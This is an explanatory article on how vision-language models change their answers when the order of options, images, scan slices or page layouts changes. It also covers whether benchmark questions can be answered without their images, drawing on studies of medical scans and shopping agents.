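Temperature also affects the estimate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the excess due to option order shrinks from 5.2 points at temperature 0 to an average of 1.7 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. Paruchuri and colleagues argue that random variation masks the effect at the higher temperatures, since a question that already flips on repeated input cannot flip any further. Their second measure, the swing in accuracy between orderings after correcting for noise, falls by only about a quarter. Still, users at these temperatures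 would see most of the flips even if the order stayed the same.

### How much of this is about images?

Three of the five types of reordering, those of answer options, passages and ranked documents, mainly test how the models read text. Two of the three option-order datasets, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, contain no images, and the published averages for option order appear to use only those two. The passages and ranked documents are also text. Averaging only the two types that involve images raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 13.4% to 17.5% and gives Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5 the same rate, 19.5%.

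The third option-order dataset, MathVision, consists of math problems with diagrams. When the options were reordered, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 29% of these problems and Flash on 35%. In the same experiments, Pro changed its answer on only 10% of MMLU-Pro questions and 6% of CommonsenseQA questions.

Models may flip more on MathVision because its questions are harder, not because images make option order matter more. Pro also flipped on 30% of a sample of MedXpertQA questions, which were text. (The figure in the table above is 20%, and these rates can vary considerably between samples and settings.) The verified results of the repeated-input control don't include MathVision, so the share of its flips due to order is unknown. A cleaner test would give a model the same problem twice, once with a diagram and once with an equivalent description in words.

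The image-reordering results come mostly from MedFrameQA, which kept 195 of its 200 questions after the researchers excluded those that refer to images by position. The other dataset, Mantis-Eval, kept only 18, so one flip changes its flip rate by more than five percentage points. MedFrameQA questions have two to five images. Questions with two images have only two possible orders, so the researchers repeated those orders to reach six calls.

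The highest rate in the table, the 50% average for mixed text and images, is also the hardest to interpret. Most of these questions call for a written paragraph, so Paruchuri and colleagues asked Gemini Pro to judge whether the six answers were equivalent. The exact text differed on at least 81% of questions in every test, which is normal for free writing, so the judge had to decide which differences mattered. On one dataset with short factual answers, the judge's flip rate for the Gemini models was 5 to 11 percentage points higher than the rate from comparing answers directly with the answer key. Some of the extra flips may be real, since the direct comparison misses changes from one wrong answer to another. But there is no published flip rate for this type of question with the input unchanged, and a model may well contradict itself in one of six paragraphs written from the same input.

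### Separating noise from bias

A reordering could affect answers in two ways. It could make a particular question harder in an unpredictable way, or it could push the answers to many questions in the same direction. Paruchuri and colleagues try to separate these with an item-response model, a type of statistical model that examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Their version is

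$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_i\,(\theta_m - \beta_i - \delta_{f,d,o} - \gamma_{i,o})$$

The stability measure, *p*, is the probability that a model gives its own most common answer to question *i* in ordering *o*. The model's ability is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *β*, and *α* determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two more terms describe the effects of order. Ordering noise, *γ*, is the effect of one ordering on one question, and systematic bias, *δ*, is an effect that all questions in dataset *d* share under the same ordering number.

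The typical size of the noise term is 0.09 for options, 0.10 for documents and passages, 0.15 for images and 0.27 for mixed material. For example, if a model gives its usual answer 73% of the time on a question with *α* = 1, an ordering that is harder by the typical amount lowers this to 70% for images and 71% for options. The uncertainty intervals also overlap (0.05 to 0.12 for options and 0.08 to 0.23 for images), so the evidence that images are noisier than options is weak.

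These effects look far too small to produce flip rates of 24% to 50%. One reason is that *γ* has no subscript for the model, so it captures only orderings that are harder for all 18 models. If Gemini does worse on one ordering and Claude does worse on another, the formula counts most of this as chance. It therefore estimates how much the models find the same orderings difficult, which is much narrower than each model's sensitivity to order.

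The bias term *δ* is also easy to misread. Its tiny value for options, 0.003, is not evidence that models have stopped preferring certain positions. The ordering number *o* means only "first sample", "second sample" and so on. If the researchers draw orderings at random for each question, the third ordering of one question is unrelated to the third ordering of the next, so even a model that always answered A would have a *δ* close to zero.

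For mixed material, *δ* is 4.8, which would lower a probability of 73% to 2%. An order effect that large is implausible. Paruchuri and colleagues warn that their judge model may have inflated this estimate, and it is best ignored.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, offer a simpler way to separate flips from position bias, which they tested on 41 open text-only models. It requires that each option appear equally often in every position, as in circular evaluation. A question with a stable answer then contributes one pick to each position, so only flipped questions can make the overall distribution uneven. This gives an exact formula:

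$$\text{unevenness of all picks} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{unevenness of picks on flipped questions}$$

Both kinds of unevenness are standard deviations, across positions, of each position's share of picks. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a slight lean (0.05) gets the same overall score, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with a strong lean (0.20). A model can therefore have a low bias score and still flip often. Facet-Probe publishes only flip rates, so its results don't show whether the best models favor one position when they do flip.

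### Do more capable models flip less?

Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between estimated ability and average flip rate is −0.95. A value of −1 would mean that the order of the models by ability is exactly the reverse of their order by flip rate.

This number is less impressive than it looks. The 18 models are not independent, since nine of them come from two families, Qwen3.5-VL and InternVL3.5. The researchers also estimated ability from the same answers they used to count flips. As the first section showed, flips guarantee some errors, so a model's accuracy limits how often it can flip. With six orderings, though, that limit has no effect below 83% accuracy, so it alone can't explain the trend among the weaker models.

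Ok and colleagues found the same correlation, −0.95, between accuracy and flip rate in their text-only models. It held where the limit had no effect, and when they measured accuracy and flips on different questions. Each data point was one model on one benchmark, so the correlation partly reflects that easy benchmarks produce few flips. Still, it suggests that the trend in Facet-Probe is not just an artifact.

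They also found a likely reason. In about 85% of random pairs of one flipped and one stable question, the model's top two options are closer in probability on the flipped question. A more capable model has fewer questions with such close probabilities, which fits the previous section's explanation of flips.

Increasing model size reduced answer flips much more in the Qwen3.5-VL family than in InternVL3.5. The average flip rate fell steadily from 62% in the smallest Qwen3.5-VL model to 31% in the largest. The four InternVL3.5 models, with 4 to 38 billion parameters, all had rates between 38% and 42%.

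The proprietary models were generally steadier, but ChatGPT 5.4-mini and the open Qwen3.5-VL-27B both averaged 31%. The comparison is uneven because the proprietary models could write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, while the open models were limited to 512 or 2,048. Several of the larger open models also ran in a compressed form, which may have made them less stable. Facet-Probe therefore compares products as people might run them, and doesn't show that proprietary training makes a model less sensitive to order.

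Ismithdeen and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Promptception*, but they tested older models and mostly changed the wording of instructions. An instruction to be careless can change a model's answers even if reordering the options does not.

### Tests since May 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in Facet-Probe, dates from February 2026, according to *RiskReason* (2026), and is no longer Google's latest. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, compares four newer models: Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. As of November 2026, no research preprint seems to have tested whether these four change their answers when the order changes. Their developers may have run such tests privately, but Paruchuri and colleagues found no flip rate in any of the model documentation they checked. The capability trend suggests that the newer models flip less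 often than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

More recent studies of VLMs use smaller open models from before May. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B on three video question-answering benchmarks, with ten option orders for each question. The flip rate ranged from 41% to 66% across models and benchmarks, while reordering changed the score by at most 5.8 points. Of the answers that were correct in one ordering, 39% were wrong in at least one other.

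Random variation can't explain these flips, because exact repeats within a run always gave the same answer. In a separate run, the most common answer over the ten orders changed for at most 3.7% of questions. On two of the benchmarks, the flips also reversed the ranking of InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL in one of the ten orders.

Zhu and colleagues then changed which frames the models saw. VLMs usually receive a few evenly spaced frames from a video, and evaluation software differs in where it takes the first one. Two common methods choose frames that are offset by only half the gap between frames. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they led to different answers on 23.6% of questions, even after taking the most common answer over ten option orders. The two scores were still within a point of each other. Unlike reordering the options, changing the frames changes the evidence, so a different answer can be reasonable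 if the new frames show something else. But someone asking about the whole video would not expect the answer to depend on which frames were sampled.

The position of the image in the prompt can matter more than the order of the options. Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, tested seven open VLMs on six datasets, keeping the options in the same order and reading each answer from the probabilities of the option labels. Each flip rate in the table is how often the answer differed from the one given with the image first, so it compares only two presentations.

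| Position of the image | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First, before the instruction | | 70.8% |
| Between instruction and question | 4.2% | 70.9% |
| Between question and options | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Last, after the options | 41.0% | 52.2% |

Reordering options usually leaves average accuracy almost unchanged, but here accuracy falls by 18.6 points. The effect depends heavily on the model. With the image last, the four Qwen models changed 27.6% of their answers and the other three models changed 58.9%. On a dataset of pet breeds, the accuracy of those three fell from 57.4% to 4.3%.

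Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, likewise found that three VLMs did better on three benchmarks with the image before the question. By contrast, *Ask Twice, Look Twice* found almost no difference in accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B on yes/no questions, possibly because those questions have no list of options to read. In Zhang's results, moving the image from before the question to after it lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, and moving it past the options lowers it by another 15.2.

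## Does a correct answer show that the model used the image?

A correct answer shows that a VLM used the image only if the model could not have found the answer in the text. The usual check is an image-removed test, in which an evaluator sends the same questions without their images and measures how far accuracy falls. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four proprietary models from 2025. The models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks without the images.

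### How the text gives an answer away

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a medical journal. The question is "What is the diagnosis?", and the options are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. The question includes no information about the patient. Without the image, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all gave the correct answer, dermatomyositis, and they gave it again when the options were in a different order.

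The wrong options can reveal the right one. Suppose the options for a photograph are "brown dog", "black dog", "brown cat" and "brown horse". The question writer probably started from "brown dog" and changed one word at a time, so the correct answer is the option that has most in common with the others. A model can also rely on what is usually true, such as by choosing the disease that examiners ask about most. Or it may have memorized the question, since many benchmarks are publicly available online with their answers.

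Asadi and colleagues measured how well one benchmark's questions can be answered from their wording alone. They trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it scored higher than the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. A model without that training may not pick up the same patterns, so this result is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about VLMs.

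They also found that Gemini 3 Pro, tested without the images, scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. The name gives no information about the missing images, so the model had presumably learned something about the benchmark itself.

### Medical questions without their images

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six models in 2025, all of which now have successors. They used 743 questions from the journal NEJM and 1,141 from JAMA. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. These have five options, so random guessing would average 20%. The table gives accuracy for five of the models.

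| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without | 175 questions, with images | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 86.59% | 82.91% | 66.28% | 37.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 84.84% | 74.93% | 67.42% | 37.14% |
| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 84.75% | 82.65% | 61.71% | 37.71% |
| o4-mini | 75.91% | 66.49% | 80.46% | 78.44% | 58.86% | 33.71% |
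| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 69.94% | 68.89% | 46.29% | 3.43% |

GPT-5's accuracy drops 13 points on NEJM when the images are removed, but less than four on JAMA. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged most JAMA questions solvable from the text, so a high score on JAMA is weak evidence that a model can read medical images. The small drop isn't necessarily a fault in the model, since a doctor who reads a full case history may not need the image either.

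The 175 questions are a stricter test because the clinicians had found no clue in their text. GPT-5 still answered 66 of them correctly without the image, when guessing would get about 35 right, and luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Experts therefore cannot reliably spot questions that can be answered without the image just by reading them.

GPT-4o scored only 3.43% because it usually refused to answer. It lost just one point on JAMA, so it seems to have answered when the case history was sufficient and declined when it wasn't, which is what most users would want. But refusals make an image-removed test harder to interpret. On the 175 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 43 points and GPT-5's by 29, and the larger drop doesn't mean that GPT-4o makes more use of images. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) has the same problem. Almost none of GPT-4o's replies without an image were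 a valid A or B, so the 66-point gap between its scores with and without images is partly due to the format of its replies.

The models may have guessed because the prompt told them to reply only with an option. Gu and colleagues therefore replaced one of the wrong options with "Unknown". GPT-5 still chose the correct disease on 42.86% of the questions, up from 37.71%. If it had never chosen "Unknown" and had divided its answers among the other four options in the same proportions as before, its accuracy would have risen to about 45%. So GPT-5 seems to have treated "Unknown" mostly as a wrong option that was easy to rule out.

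### Shuffling the options with and without images

Gu and colleagues then shuffled the options of the 175 questions once. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.71% to 32.00% without images but rose from 66.28% to 70.85% with them. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also fell without images and rose with them. o4-mini's accuracy stayed the same without images and fell by three points with them.

Gu and colleagues suggest that models rely on familiar answer positions when they have no image, and that an image gives them a steadier basis for their answers. Memorization could also explain the drop. In the published examples, the original options are in alphabetical order, so shuffling them makes a question less similar to any copy in the training data.

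The evidence for either explanation is weak. GPT-5 lost ten correct answers overall without images and gained eight with them. The paper says that the gain may be random. The loss may also be random, since chance alone could fairly easily produce a net loss of ten if more than about 20 answers changed between right and wrong.

Accuracy with images stayed fairly steady, but many individual answers could still have changed. GPT-5 had 116 correct answers before the shuffle and 124 after it. At one extreme, eight answers went from wrong to right and nothing else changed. At the other, all 59 wrong answers became right and 51 right ones became wrong. Both cases give 70.85% accuracy, but the flip rate is 5% in the first and 63% in the second. The paper reports only accuracy, so we can't tell from it where in that range GPT-5 falls.

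### Changing the wrong options

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced between one and four of the wrong options with options from other questions. These are GPT-5's results.

| Wrong options replaced | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.71% | 66.28% |
| 1 | 33.14% | 69.71% |
| 2 | 29.24% | 73.71% |
| 3 | 24.27% | 86.29% |
| 4 | 20.00% | 90.86% |

Without images, GPT-5's accuracy falls to chance when all four wrong options are replaced, so the original wrong options must have been helping the model. They may have pointed to the correct answer, or the full list may have matched a question the model had memorized. A preference for common diagnoses is a less likely explanation, because it should still have helped when the new options were diseases taken from other questions.

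With images, accuracy rises because the new options are easier to rule out. Gu and colleagues treat this as a sign of shallow elimination, but GPT-5's scores in the last row, 20% without the image and 91% with it, are also the clearest evidence in their study that the model uses the image.

### Changing the image

Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that showed a disease from the wrong options. The text stayed the same, but the correct answer changed. GPT-5 fell from 83.33% to 51.67%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.83% to 47.50%. (These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 40. They do fit 120 trials, so each question probably counted three times.)

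The paper concludes that the models depend on learned associations between images and answers. However, a model that ignored the new image and repeated its old correct answer would score zero, and random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 gave the new correct answer more than half the time, so it must have used the images to some extent.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder to diagnose. They found the images through a web search and checked that each one matched its disease. In one published example, the original answer was Chiari I malformation and the new image showed a cerebral aneurysm. All five models answered Paget disease rather than Chiari I malformation, which suggests that they responded to the new image but misread it. Asking doctors to diagnose the new images would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from harder images.

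### Image-removed tests in 2026

The next table gives results from Asadi and colleagues for three models. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of the MMMU exam, MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has medical questions with images. The scores without images come from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, with / without images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with / without | Gemini 3 Pro, with / without |
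|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% / 47.9% | 68.0% / 49.6% | 81.0% / 44.6% |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% / 43.8% | 63.5% / 44.9% | 68.8% / 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% / 43.9% | 65.9% / 49.2% | 77.8% / 37.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest scores with images and the lowest without them. The gap between the two is about twice as wide as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, either because the newer model gets more from images or because it declines to answer more often when they are missing. Asadi and colleagues write that every model's score without images was larger than the accuracy that images added, but their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

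The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images can also be misleading, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scores 80% on it with images would keep 63% of its accuracy by guessing at random. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 also keeps 63%, but this falls to 45% after subtracting 25 percentage points, the accuracy expected from guessing, from its scores with and without images.

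A model's accuracy without the image also depends on how the prompt is worded. In the main test, the prompt did not mention that the image was missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that it was missing and asked for a best guess, accuracy fell in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and rose in five. An evaluator who asks for a guess may underestimate how many questions the model can answer from text alone.

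Some kinds of question depend on the image far more than others. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared ten domains, including radiology, documents and video frames, and found that the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points, depending on the domain. No single adjustment can therefore correct every benchmark score. At least one of the five models tested was right without the image on 46.1% of the questions. That figure is harder to interpret, because five independent random guesses among four options would include a right answer 76% of the time.

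Even a careful test with the image removed shows only whether the model needed the image. A model that can answer from the text alone may still have used the image when it was provided, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the model's output alone cannot show whether it did. Asadi and colleagues likewise don't claim that models never use images.

A model may also need only a rough impression of the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that removing 75% of the image tokens barely changed accuracy on one benchmark. A more precise test removes only the part of the image needed to answer the question. An experiment in the next section does this by deleting the brain-scan slices that show a lesion.

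### Filtering out questions that need no image

MMStar and MMMU-Pro are attempts to fix older benchmarks. Their designers tested candidate questions on text-only language models and dropped those the models could answer. This helps, but a newer model may have learned more or may use clues that the screening models missed. GPT-5.1 still answered 47.9% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images. Publishing the benchmarks also makes the filter less effective, because the remaining questions can end up in later training data.

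In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) repeated the screening with five newer models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Each model answered every question eight times without the image. Average accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. They removed yes/no questions that were answered correctly more than 80% of the time and other questions that were answered correctly more than 50% of the time, which cut 40.7% of the total. Averaging 40 answers per question makes it much less likely that a good question is removed because of a lucky guess.

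They then removed questions that almost every model got right and questions with faulty answers. The ranking of 27 VLMs on the remaining 7,262 questions was nearly the same as on the full set. Most models moved by at most one place, although GPT-5 dropped from fifth to eighth and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd. So a benchmark can rank models fairly well even if many of its questions don't need the image. Average scores fell by 20.3 points, but removing the easiest questions was bound to cause some of that drop.

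Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter called B-Clean, which drops every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. Much of this could be luck, since three models guessing independently among four options would remove 58% of the questions.

The filter also keeps questions whose text points to the wrong answer. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues sensibly advise using B-Clean scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

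*Beyond Correct Answers* avoids the need for screening by pairing each question with two images that have opposite answers. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text gets exactly one of the two right, so it scores 50% however much it has memorized about the question.

### Taking away the options

Open-ended evaluation also avoids clues in the options, because the model gets no options. It writes its own answer, and a grader compares that answer with the key. Rosenthal and colleagues tested their seven open models this way and compared the resulting ranking with the multiple-choice ranking.

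They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and checks whether both tests put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when half the pairs are in the same order, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Tau was highest on V\*Bench, at 0.67, which means that about 84% of the pairs were in the same order on both tests. It was 0.52 on HRBench-4K (76% of the pairs) and only 0.09 on A-OKVQA (55%).

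Seven models give only 21 pairs, so these values are imprecise. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would have a tau above 0.3 or below −0.3 about a third of the time. A low value on A-OKVQA is also unsurprising because most of the models' scores there are close together. The questions may also contribute. A-OKVQA asks about general knowledge, where a sensible free-text answer can differ from the key, while V\*Bench asks about visual details that usually have one correct description.

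Rosenthal and colleagues used a language model as the grader and did not systematically check its judgments. The grader came from the same family as some of the models they tested. If its error rate were the same for every model, the ranking would mostly stay the same, but a bias of two or three points toward its own family could change the order on A-OKVQA. The tau values therefore show that the two methods rank the models differently, but not which ranking is more accurate.

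In a further test, each model received its own free-text answer before choosing among the options. Most models scored higher than in the open-ended test, but the rankings still didn't consistently match. The options seem to affect a model's choice even after it has written its own answer.

The strongest evidence on a current model comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 522 open-ended questions about things people can infer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. Reviewers rejected questions that were ambiguous or tested only perception. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, while people scored 93.1%. On the still-image questions alone, its score fell from 55.6% to 2.4% when the images were removed.

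Claude Opus 5 graded the answers in both conditions against criteria written by people, so a modest bias could not explain a gap of 47 points. Without the images or videos, GPT-6 Astra answered only four of the 522 questions correctly in all three attempts, and its successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers. A correct answer on this benchmark is therefore much better evidence that the model used the image than one on MMMU-Pro is.

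## What happens when a model reads real medical scans?

Some VLMs change their diagnosis of a real brain scan when the prompt reverses the order of the two possible diseases. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLMs on MRI scans from 90 patients with brain tumors. On one type of scan, GPT-5.4 was right for 72.2% of patients and changed its answer for 5.6% when the order was reversed. MedGemma-27B, a Google model with extra training on medical data, was right for 63.6% and changed its answer for 59.1%.

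### The scans and the question

Half of the patients had a glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumor that had spread from another organ such as the lung or breast. The two can look very similar on a scan. Khoramfar and colleagues took every diagnosis from a laboratory examination of the tissue, so the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the images. The scans came from several hospitals rather than a public benchmark, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

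Each patient had two types of scan, and the models saw one type at a time. For a T1CE scan, the patient is injected with a contrast agent that leaks out where the tumor has damaged the barrier between blood and brain, which makes the active parts of the tumor stand out. A T2 scan is sensitive to water, so it shows the swelling around the tumor better.

A scan is a stack of slices, typically about 20. The models received each slice as a separate image with a neutral tag such as "Image 1", and had to answer GBM (glioblastoma), MET (metastasis) or UNSURE. They also had to list the slices that showed the tumor and name the side of the brain it was on.

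The researchers then changed one aspect of the presentation at a time. In the swapped prompt, metastasis came before glioblastoma wherever the two appeared together, including in the list of allowed answers. Each flip rate in the table comes from comparing the original presentation with one altered version.

| Model and scan | Correct | UNSURE | Flips, names swapped | Flips, slices reversed | Flips, slices shuffled |
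|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T1CE | 80.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 63.3% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4, T1CE | 72.2% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 52.2% | 8.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T1CE | 60.0% | 3.3% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 45.6% | 28.9% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| MedGemma-27B, T1CE | 63.6% | 2.3% | 59.1% | 23.9% | 19.3% |
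| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 47.8% | 34.4% | 67.8% | 48.9% | 57.8% |

MedGemma scores slightly higher than Qwen on both types of scan but changes its answer about four times as often when the names swap places. Someone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick MedGemma, the less stable model, and its medical training might make that choice look even safer.

With 90 patients, GPT-5.4 isn't clearly more accurate than MedGemma either. On T1CE scans, their 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, running from 62.2% to 81.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 53.4% to 73.9% for MedGemma. The difference in their flip rates is much clearer. GPT-5.4's rate of 5.6% represents five patients, with an interval from 1.1% to 11.1%, while MedGemma's interval runs from 48.9% to 69.3%.

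The low T2 scores partly reflect caution, because UNSURE answers don't count as correct. MedGemma was right for 73% of the patients it did diagnose from T2 scans, compared with 57% for GPT-5.4. So MedGemma was not simply guessing, even though its T2 flip rate is close to the 66.7% expected from picking among the three answers at random. Conventional classifiers reached 78% to 79% on T2 scans, so the images do contain useful information, but the researchers trained these classifiers for this task and gave them tumor outlines drawn by experts.

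### How many flips go from one cancer to the other?

The flip rate counts a change from GBM to MET the same as a change from GBM to UNSURE, although the first is more serious. For MedGemma on T1CE scans, the published breakdown is enough to separate the two. It covers 88 patients, because two scans had too many slices for the model. MedGemma changed its answer for 52 of them when the names swapped places. Nine of those answers changed to UNSURE and at most two changed from it, so for at least 41 patients (47% of the 88), the answer changed from one cancer to the other.

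These flips hardly show up in accuracy. Of the 52 flips, 21 count as going from correct to wrong and 22 from wrong to correct, so MedGemma's accuracy with the names swapped must lie between 55% and 67%, close to the original 63.6%. Khoramfar and colleagues don't report how many flips went from glioblastoma to metastasis and how many went the other way. That breakdown would show whether the model favors the disease named first.

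On T2 scans, MedGemma's answer flipped between the two orders for 67.8% of patients, so at most 32.2% can have received the correct diagnosis in both. By the bound from the first section, its average error across the two orders is at least 33.9%, half the flip rate, if UNSURE counts as an error. This bound is less useful, since MedGemma failed to give the correct diagnosis for 52.2% of patients in the original order alone.

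The minimum error rate is lower still if only wrong diagnoses count as errors. MedGemma changed its answer for 61 patients. Seven of those answers changed to UNSURE and up to 31 may have started as UNSURE, so at least 23 switched from one cancer to the other. At least one of the two diagnoses was wrong for each of those 23 patients, so at least 23 of the 180 answers, or about 13%, were wrong diagnoses.

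### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Khoramfar and colleagues turned random sampling off, but they don't report sending the same input twice to see whether the answer changed. When Paruchuri and colleagues sent two Gemini models the same medical questions six times, 3% to 15% of the questions got more than one answer. The lack of this check therefore matters most for the small flip rates, because random variation could account for much of the 5.6% for GPT-5.4 and the 6.7% for Gemini.

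The other altered presentations can roughly substitute for the missing control, because random variation contributes to every flip rate and so is unlikely to be much larger than the smallest one. For MedGemma on T1CE scans, the smallest is 13.6%, from moving the slices with the tumor to the end. That leaves about 45 points of its 59.1% flip rate unexplained by random variation. For GPT-5.4, the smallest is 3.3%, which leaves only two patients' flips unexplained.

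GPT-5.4's T2 results also suggest that its original run was unusually poor. All six changes to the presentation moved more answers from wrong to correct than the reverse, which would have raised accuracy from 52% to roughly 57–61%. It is more likely that the original run happened to go badly than that rewording the prompt, swapping the names and shuffling the slices all help a model read a scan. Every flip rate uses that run as its reference, so if it did go badly, all six rates would be too high.

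### Reversed and shuffled slices

Reversing the slices is a fairer test than shuffling them. Neighboring slices show neighboring tissue, and reversal keeps them together, so a reader can still follow a tumor from one slice to the next. Shuffling breaks this continuity and makes the scan harder to read, so some of the changes in answers it causes may be reasonable.

Lost continuity can't fully explain the flips, though. MedGemma flipped on 48.9% of T2 scans after reversal and on 48.9% to 57.8% across three different shuffles. Gemini flipped more often after reversal than after shuffling on both types of scan.

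Reversal also changed where the models located the tumor. GPT-5.4 switched between left and right on 20.5% of T2 scans, although the individual images had not changed. The prompt didn't specify which side of the image was the patient's left, so this ambiguity may have contributed.

The models' lists of tumor slices, by contrast, matched the experts' lists about equally well in every presentation. Khoramfar and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of slices on both lists by the number on at least one. For GPT-5.4 on T2 scans, the average overlap stayed between 0.77 and 0.80. They conclude that finding the tumor and diagnosing it are separate abilities in these models. That may be true, but the average overlap can stay steady while individual lists change, just as accuracy can stay steady while individual answers flip.

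### Removing the slices that show the tumor

Two neuroradiologists had outlined the tumor and the swelling on every slice. Khoramfar and colleagues deleted every slice that contained outlined tissue and asked for a diagnosis again. With the main evidence gone, they expected a careful reader to answer UNSURE. The table shows the share of patients who still received a diagnosis.

| Model | T1CE, full scan | T1CE, tumor slices removed | T2, full scan | T2, tumor slices removed |
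|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 58.9% | 90.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 26.7% | 91.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.7% | 31.1% | 71.1% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 97.7% | 76.1% | 65.6% | 27.8% |

All four models gave fewer diagnoses without the tumor slices, so they respond to what those slices show. But MedGemma still diagnosed 76.1% of patients from T1CE scans without those slices, and Gemini diagnosed 58.9%. Gemini had the highest accuracy on the complete T1CE scans, so high accuracy there didn't mean that it would abstain when the evidence was missing. Qwen abstained on 98.9% of T2 scans without the tumor slices, but also on 28.9% of the complete ones.

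Some evidence may remain in the other slices, because a large tumor can push aside tissue well beyond its edges. The outlines also covered fewer slices on T1CE scans (a median of 39% of the stack) than on T2 scans (55%), probably because swelling is easier to see on T2. The shortened T1CE stacks may therefore have kept some slices with faint swelling, which could partly explain why every model gave more diagnoses from them.

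Khoramfar and colleagues don't report the accuracy of these diagnoses, which would help show whether the models were guessing. If the models were right about half the time, they probably were, but if they were right much more often, the remaining slices must have contained useful signs.

### What it means for a hospital

A hospital's software would probably always name the two diseases in whichever order a programmer happened to choose, so its doctors would never see an answer flip. If two hospitals used MedGemma with opposite orders, they would get different answers for about three in five of these patients' T1CE scans. That is a good reason not to rely on MedGemma for this task with this prompt.

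The study can't show whether patients would be harmed, because no clinician saw the answers. A radiologist might catch the mistakes or be misled by them. The models also worked from one type of scan, without the patient's medical history. A doctor would usually know, for example, whether the patient had already had cancer elsewhere. Half the patients in the study had one type of tumor and half had another, whereas hospitals also see patients with other diseases or healthy brains. Newer models have since succeeded GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they may be more stable.

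### A shopping agent and the layout of a page

The best evidence from outside medicine comes from online shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store whose results page shows eight products in two rows of four. They gave a VLM a screenshot of the page and asked it to buy a good product for a typical person. They ran 500 trials in each of eight categories, such as staplers and washing machines, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags in every trial.

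This design avoids the main weakness of the brain-scan study. A model's choices may vary at random between trials, but random variation does not consistently favor the top row. If a model picks top-row products more often over thousands of trials, their position must be the cause.

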